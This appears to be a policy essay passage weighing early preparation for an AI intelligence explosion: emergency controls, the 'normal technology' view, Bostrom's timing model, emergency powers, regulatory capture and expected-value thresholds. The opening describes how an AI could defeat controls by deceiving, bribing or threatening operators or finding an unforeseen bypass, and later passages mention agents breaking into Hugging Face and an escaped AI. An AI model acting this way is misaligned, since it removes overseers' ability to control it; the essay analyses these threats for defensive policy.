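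An AI system could deceive, bribe or threaten the people who operate the switches and issue the codes. Gruetzemacher accepts this weakness, but hopes that forcing an AI system to rely on such uncertain methods would make a takeover harder to plan and might deter an attempt. The controls would also fail if the AI system found a single way around them that their designers had missed. An AI system would need to be more capable to defeat a plan with these measures, but nobody knows how much more capable.

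An emergency plan also wouldn't help if people lost control over many years, as they came to depend on AI systems and forgot how to manage without them, because there might never be a moment that called for an alarm. Apollo Research uses the term "state of vulnerability" for a world in which AI systems have so much access that a single malfunction could cause a disaster. It recommends staying out of that state for as long as possible, because each change to the systems or their uses brings another chance of disaster. If the chance of disaster were 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 33%.

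## What could early preparation cost or get wrong?

Early preparation could delay medical advances, give governments powers that they misuse, produce rules for the wrong kind of AI, and protect today's leading companies from competition. These harms could be very large with a long pause or a strict licensing system, but they are small with reporting requirements, exercises and research, which can be worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

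### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case against drastic early action. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

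Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of better AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to use them. An intelligence explosion would directly speed up only the invention. A hospital would still have to test a new system, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so they expect its effects to be gradual even if the methods improve extremely fast.

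They also accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but want to stop capable systems from gaining power. They would limit what each system can access, monitor it, and build in fail-safes. They expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

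This account describes hospitals well but AI companies poorly, because AI companies can use a new model for their own research almost at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also got access without anyone trusting them with it. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that criminal attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. An AI system that escapes can also bypass that process.

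### How restrictions could raise the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", by which they mean limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and could make people less safe.

AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that is hard to get, because the main techniques for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. A government that wanted to keep a given AI ability from spreading would have to monitor smaller and smaller projects. If it succeeded, many products would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms exploited flaws shared by Microsoft Windows machines in the 2000s.

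Restrictions can also weaken defenders. If companies stopped their models from finding software flaws, a hospital could not use them to check its systems, but a determined attacker could still train its own model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years, automated tools have been better than people at finding some flaws. These free tools have become a core part of computer defence.

They would put resilience first, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would help whether or not the buyer had used AI. Governments could pay experts to find and fix flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. These defences would still be in place if a leak or a cheaper training method made a dangerous ability widely available.

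This argument is strong for misuse, where there are many possible attackers and restricting one company does little. It is weaker for an intelligence explosion, because chips are a physical bottleneck and only a few companies have enough of them to start one. Resilience also depends on people being able to recover, which they could not do after a permanent loss of control. But better defences would make an escaped AI system less likely to cause such a loss.

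### Their response to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have considered recent progress. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

This condition matters here because an intelligence explosion is such a discontinuity. The framework can therefore show that a measure would be harmful in the normal case, but not that planning for an intelligence explosion is unnecessary.

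In August they published evidence that the exception is not close. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which they gave leading AI agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They spent less than half of their budget for running models, and mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

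The experiment suggests that research judgement is still a bottleneck. But it covered only two papers. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the agents' versions, and they may have preferred their own approach.

In November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to test regularly for progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think human institutions will limit how fast society changes, and that resilience is the most neglected defence. Their position is now compatible with much early preparation, especially better measurement.

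### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day. AI that remained under control might cure many of the diseases that kill them, so slowing its development could lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026) takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

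In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it immediately, instead of never, increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33%.

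But few people propose waiting forever. When safety improves over time in Bostrom's model, the best delay is usually between zero and several years. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 15%. Someone's chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits would rise from 80% to about 83% (0.975 × 0.85), so waiting would be better. If the work cut the risk only from 5% to 4%, that chance would fall from 95% to 93.6%, so going ahead would be better.

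Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which is too high for short delays. His own daily figure works out to about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The 2.5% rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. During a short delay, only about a third as many people would die as the model implies. At the real rate, a year's delay would be slightly worthwhile even if it only cut the risk from 5% to 4%.

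Others reject the approach entirely. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, thinks the world would agree that getting AI's benefits sooner is not worth even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). Bostrom's model usually recommends going ahead at once at that level of risk. The model leaves out future generations, whose existence also depends on avoiding extinction. It also implies that older people should be more impatient, since they have less time left. But Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

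Governments could also slow dangerous AI without slowing all of medicine. One participant in *The costs of caution*, an online debate, suggests restricting only AI on the path to dangerous abilities, but admits that the AI that automates medical research might be a general language model. Faster drug trials could make up for some of the delay. If they brought each new treatment to patients a year earlier, a one-year pause in AI research need not make patients wait longer.

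Bostrom's results also support some kinds of preparation. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. Such a pause requires good tests and someone with the power to act on their results. If the system were already improving its successors, there might be very little time to arrange either.

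### Emergency powers

A government that can stop AI research in an emergency can also misuse that power. It could stop every company except one whose owner supports the president, or exempt its own military project. In an intelligence explosion, even a short exemption could be decisive, because a few months could bring years' worth of progress.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that each new AI ability would become a reason for more control over what people may build and publish. They cite American restrictions on encryption software, which the government justified by saying that encryption would help criminals. It opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

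In a recent example, the government did not need a new AI law to put pressure on Anthropic when the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

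That case shows that officials may use security powers against a company that disagrees with them, but also that they already have such powers. In a crisis without a plan, a president would probably use whatever law was available. A legislature that acted earlier could write a narrower power that expired after 60 days unless renewed, applied the same threshold to every company and to the government's own projects, and allowed quick appeals to a court.

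Such limits would not stop a government that ignored its courts. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require powers strong enough to push society towards totalitarianism, and that a pause meant to be brief could quietly become permanent. The danger is greatest with long, worldwide restrictions, because people would have to enforce them for years and against many more projects.

### Rules that no longer fit

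Rules written for one kind of AI may not suit the next. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of laws that treat every decision as either fully automated or not. If a company has people check only the riskiest decisions, such a law might put it in the same category as a company that checks nothing. The first company would then have less reason to develop better oversight.

Thresholds based on computing power could become outdated especially fast. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a company can achieve the same result with a tenth of the computing power after about 15 months. A rule that covered only the most powerful models when it passed could soon fail to cover new models that are just as powerful but trained with less computing power. Lowering the threshold to include them would subject many more small developers to the rule.

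An outdated rule can do harm, because companies may spend their time complying with it instead of looking for new dangers. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting review dates and letting a technical agency update the details. Some preparations will also stay useful whatever the next AI systems look like, such as hiring people into government who understand AI and knowing whom to call at each company.

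### Who gains from the warnings

Many of the most prominent warnings come from companies that could profit from them. If a new law required audits costing $20 million a year, a company with $100 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%. Large companies also have more staff to advise the officials who write the rules. This can lead to what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to oversee.

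The same concern applies to foreign policy. Two days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Krasodomski (2026) argued in Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not use it as an excuse to entrench American AI companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. This is a fair response to Amodei, who has called for both a slowdown and tighter limits on China's access to chips.

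A self-interested warning can still be true, and some warnings don't appear to serve the companies' interests. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow development, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", presumably not to help Anthropic gain market share. Krasodomski still favors government action. In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, with the United States and China on board.

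Governments can judge a proposal by who would bear the burden. If only the most advanced companies must open their research to inspectors, most of the burden falls on the companies giving the warnings. A licence that every new developer must buy shifts most of it to newcomers.

### When preparing pays

Whether early preparation is worth these drawbacks depends partly on how likely an intelligence explosion is. An example with invented numbers can show how likely it would have to be. Suppose, as before, that an explosion would bring a 20% chance of permanently losing control of AI, and that losing control would kill all 8 billion people. The expected loss from an explosion would then be 1.6 billion lives.

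The cheap measure is a package of reporting, exercises and research that costs $800 million and removes 1% of the risk. If the money could otherwise have saved a life for every $5,000, it would have saved 160,000 lives elsewhere. If an intelligence explosion happens, the package saves 16 million lives in expectation.

A ten-year worldwide pause that removed 20% of the risk would save an expected 320 million lives if there would otherwise have been an intelligence explosion. If the pause also delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of all deaths, about 6 million more people would die each year, or 60 million in total.

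| Expected lives lost (millions) | No explosion | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap measure:** do not prepare | 0 | 1,600 |
| **Cheap measure:** prepare | 0.16 | 1,584.16 |
| **Long pause:** do not pause | 0 | 1,600 |
| **Long pause:** pause | 60 | 1,340 |

A measure pays if the probability of an explosion, p, is greater than its cost divided by what it saves in an explosion:

- **Cheap measure:** p > 0.16/16 = 1%
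- **Long pause:** p > 60/320, or about 19%

Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 10% should therefore support the smaller measure, which would save 1.4 million lives on balance, and oppose the pause, which would lose 28 million. These positions are consistent, although people on both sides often treat evidence for an explosion as evidence for a pause.

The threshold for the pause depends heavily on how well the pause would work. If it removed 80% of the risk, it would be worthwhile if the chance of an explosion were above about 5%. If there were a one-in-four chance that it backfired and raised the risk by 20%, for example because companies resumed with far more chips, the threshold would rise to about 38%. People who agree about the chance of an explosion can therefore disagree about whether a pause is worthwhile. The threshold for the cheap measure depends less on how well it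 would work. Even if there were a 50% chance that the measure would be obsolete when people needed it, the threshold would rise only to 2%.

The package could also improve the decision about the pause. Suppose a year of reports has a one-in-four chance of raising the estimate from 10% to 30%, and otherwise lowers it to about 3%. People could then pause only if the estimate rose, in which case a pause would save a net 36 million lives. This would save 9 million lives in expectation, far more than the package's direct benefit, but only if governments could still organise a pause in time.

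Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation. Like Christiano, they think any figure for the risk is only a personal judgement, and they add that even the effects of policies are too uncertain to estimate this way. A threshold partly answers this objection because people need only decide whether the chance is above 1%, but the other numbers are still guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour policies that would help, or at least do little harm, even if their main assumptions turned out to be wrong, which includes the cheap measure but not a ten-year pause.

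### What both sides can support

People who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion and people who expect one have different reasons to want many of the same policies. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency rules, early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help however AI develops. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion much more seriously, also want governments to require reports and pay for independent measurement.

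| Measure | Why a sceptic would want it | Why a believer would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on automated research and incidents | Replace speculation with evidence | Give early warning of an explosion |
| Outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers | Find faults that companies miss or hide | Check that people still control the research |
| Better defences for hospitals, power grids and software | Protect against criminals | Make it harder for an escaped AI system to spread |
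| More technical experts in government | Improve ordinary regulation | Have people ready to act on a warning |

Both camps supported federal measures on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, but in May, Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete ones. They warned that governments that neglected these ordinary measures might be forced to take more drastic ones later.

Some policies reduce one danger and increase the other, so the two sides cannot compromise on them. Open models let more people study AI and defend themselves with it, and they weaken the largest companies, but they also put powerful AI beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously while staying ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that millions of people have downloaded. Similarly, having only a few AI developers makes them easier to watch, but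 it also makes it easier for one company or ruler to dominate.

A law that allowed a short pause after an agreed trigger would be less divisive than a long pause now. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts before harm occurs, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A conditional law passed by a legislature would avoid the third problem, and it would largely avoid the first two if the trigger were a serious incident at the company being restricted. Sceptics and believers would still disagree about the trigger, because sceptics would want it to require clear evidence of danger and believers would want it to take effect before the evidence was clear.
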